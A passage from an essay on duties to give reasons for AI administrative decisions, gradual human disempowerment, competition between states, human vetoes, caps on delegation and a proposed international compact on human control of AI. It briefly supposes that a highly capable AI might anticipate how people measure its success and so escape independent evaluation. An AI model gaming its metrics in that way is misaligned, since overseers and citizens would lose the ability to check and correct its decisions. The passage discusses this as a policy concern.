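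In the model, a person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. Oberman acknowledges that people can also use advice to form their own plan, like a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a different road. Reasons are supposed to help people do this. Because the model leaves it out, the model shows the danger of approving bare conclusions but not whether reasons would reduce that danger. Reasons could also increase it, since AI is already very persuasive and a well-written justification might build reliance faster than a bare recommendation.

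The benefits agency could borrow the idea of an outside limit by sending officials a random 30% of files without any output from the system. No official could then follow the system's output on more than about 70% of her files. She would also keep practising, which matters because Oberman's safeguards do not restore skills that people lose through disuse. But the managers who set the 30% also use AI, and might lower it on AI advice. Oberman says the result covers one person's relationship with an adviser and does not show that any limit would hold across a whole society.

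### Whether competition would defeat the duty

A country that delays AI decisions until it has reasons for them may be outcompeted by countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. If only some countries accept that loss, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence.

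This objection is strongest in defence and financial trading, where a delay of seconds can cause serious losses. It is weaker for a benefits agency, which doesn't compete for claimants. A national law that requires all lenders to give reasons also doesn't put one at a disadvantage against another. The duty may therefore last longest in areas such as benefits, immigration and criminal justice, where the state has great power over individuals, although even there governments will be able to save money by replacing officials with AI.

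Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates institutions that drop human deliberation because it is slow. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without protective measures. Measures such as ways to contest decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it. These figures illustrate one researcher's assumptions and are not a forecast. They are consistent with the safeguard argument, which claims only that giving reasons slows the loss. An extra decade would be valuable if people used it to find a better safeguard.

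The duty could also deprive people of better decisions. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that an AI whose advantage comes from thinking in ways people cannot would lose that advantage if it had to reason only in ways they could follow. The paper calls better results the strongest argument for letting AI govern. When a family loses its income because of an official's mistake that an AI would have avoided, that family is harmed for the sake of preserving human judgment for everyone else.

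But anyone who defends government by AI on the basis of its results needs to know what those results are. *Cognitive Comparability* says that citizens must be able to compare them independently with what would have happened otherwise. A very capable system might make this hard by changing the circumstances and by anticipating how people will measure its success. So even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to keep some people who can judge cases without the system. This is a reason to have people decide a sample of cases, but not to make every hospital use a worse diagnostic tool. Letting the system grant claims without review, as the health insurer does, would also spare claimants much of the burden.

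### When AI writes the reasons and hears the appeals

Duties to give reasons could be met without any human judging the case. Suppose an AI system refuses a claim and a second model writes an accurate letter explaining why. The claimant's own AI assistant reads the letter and files an appeal, which the tribunal's model rejects with a full judgment, all within four seconds. Kulveit and colleagues warn of something similar. They say that people may need still more AI to review what AI has decided, and that the law could become too complex for citizens to use without it.

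*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that human officials often cannot report what influenced them, so their written reasons record only what they say they did. Researchers may eventually be able to inspect an AI system's actual reasoning, and other AI systems could help oversee it. If this works, the claimant may get truer reasons than any official gave her. That would benefit her, but it would not keep anyone in practice at judging claims, which the safeguard argument depends on.

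Claimants may need AI more than anyone else in the exchange, so banning it would be a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that could argue faithfully for people's interests. It would be better than a ban to make sure that people still decide some of the cases. In an invented example, the tribunal receives 40,000 appeals a year and gives a random 2% of them to twenty human members, who each decide 40 cases without seeing the model's judgment. If the model wrongly rejected 5% of all appeals, the sample would contain about 40 of these mistakes. Abiri's conditions for a genuine review would also apply, so the agency could not choose which cases the members heard, and the members would have full access to the record.

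### Understanding without the power to refuse

An institution can give perfect reasons for its decisions and still not listen to the people they affect. A rentier state, which does not depend on taxing its citizens, could honestly explain every decision and still ignore them. According to the disempowerment thesis, states serve people partly because they need their taxes and labour, and a duty to give reasons does not create that need.

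Reasons can make the powers people still have more effective. A voter who knows why the agency refuses people with relapses can vote for a party that promises to change the rule, and a court that knows the reason can strike the rule down. A duty to give reasons therefore depends on elections and courts that still have power of their own, which it might help preserve but could not replace.

A human veto lets people block a decision, which a duty to give reasons does not do by itself. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) distinguishes a system whose outputs people *can* override from one that cannot act until a person has made a judgment. The second is stronger, but it can also turn into rubber-stamping, because an operator's judgment can weaken while she keeps her formal authority, as *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns. A veto works better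 combined with a duty to give reasons, because an operator who has to explain her own decision cannot simply click "approve", and the veto lets her act on what she finds.

A cap on delegation reserves some decisions for people, as the "non-delegable core" does. Caputo suggests people might keep control of decisions such as how much risk from AI is acceptable and when the military may use autonomous systems. Sahoo would reserve some important choices even if AI would decide better, because people lose the ability to deliberate when they stop deliberating. Caps are easier to check than reasons, since an inspector only has to find out who decided. But caps are blunt and give up the most accuracy, so by Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning they also create the strongest temptation to cheat.

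International agreements are the only one of these measures aimed directly at competition between states. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

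- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The proposal responds mainly to the danger that AI will soon improve itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems. None of the four guardrails would give the woman with the bad back a reason why she was refused. A benefits system that did exactly what ministers wanted could satisfy them all, even if no official or claimant understood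 its decisions. But if the compact slowed the race between states, each government would find it easier to keep enough people who can understand and dispute what its systems decide.
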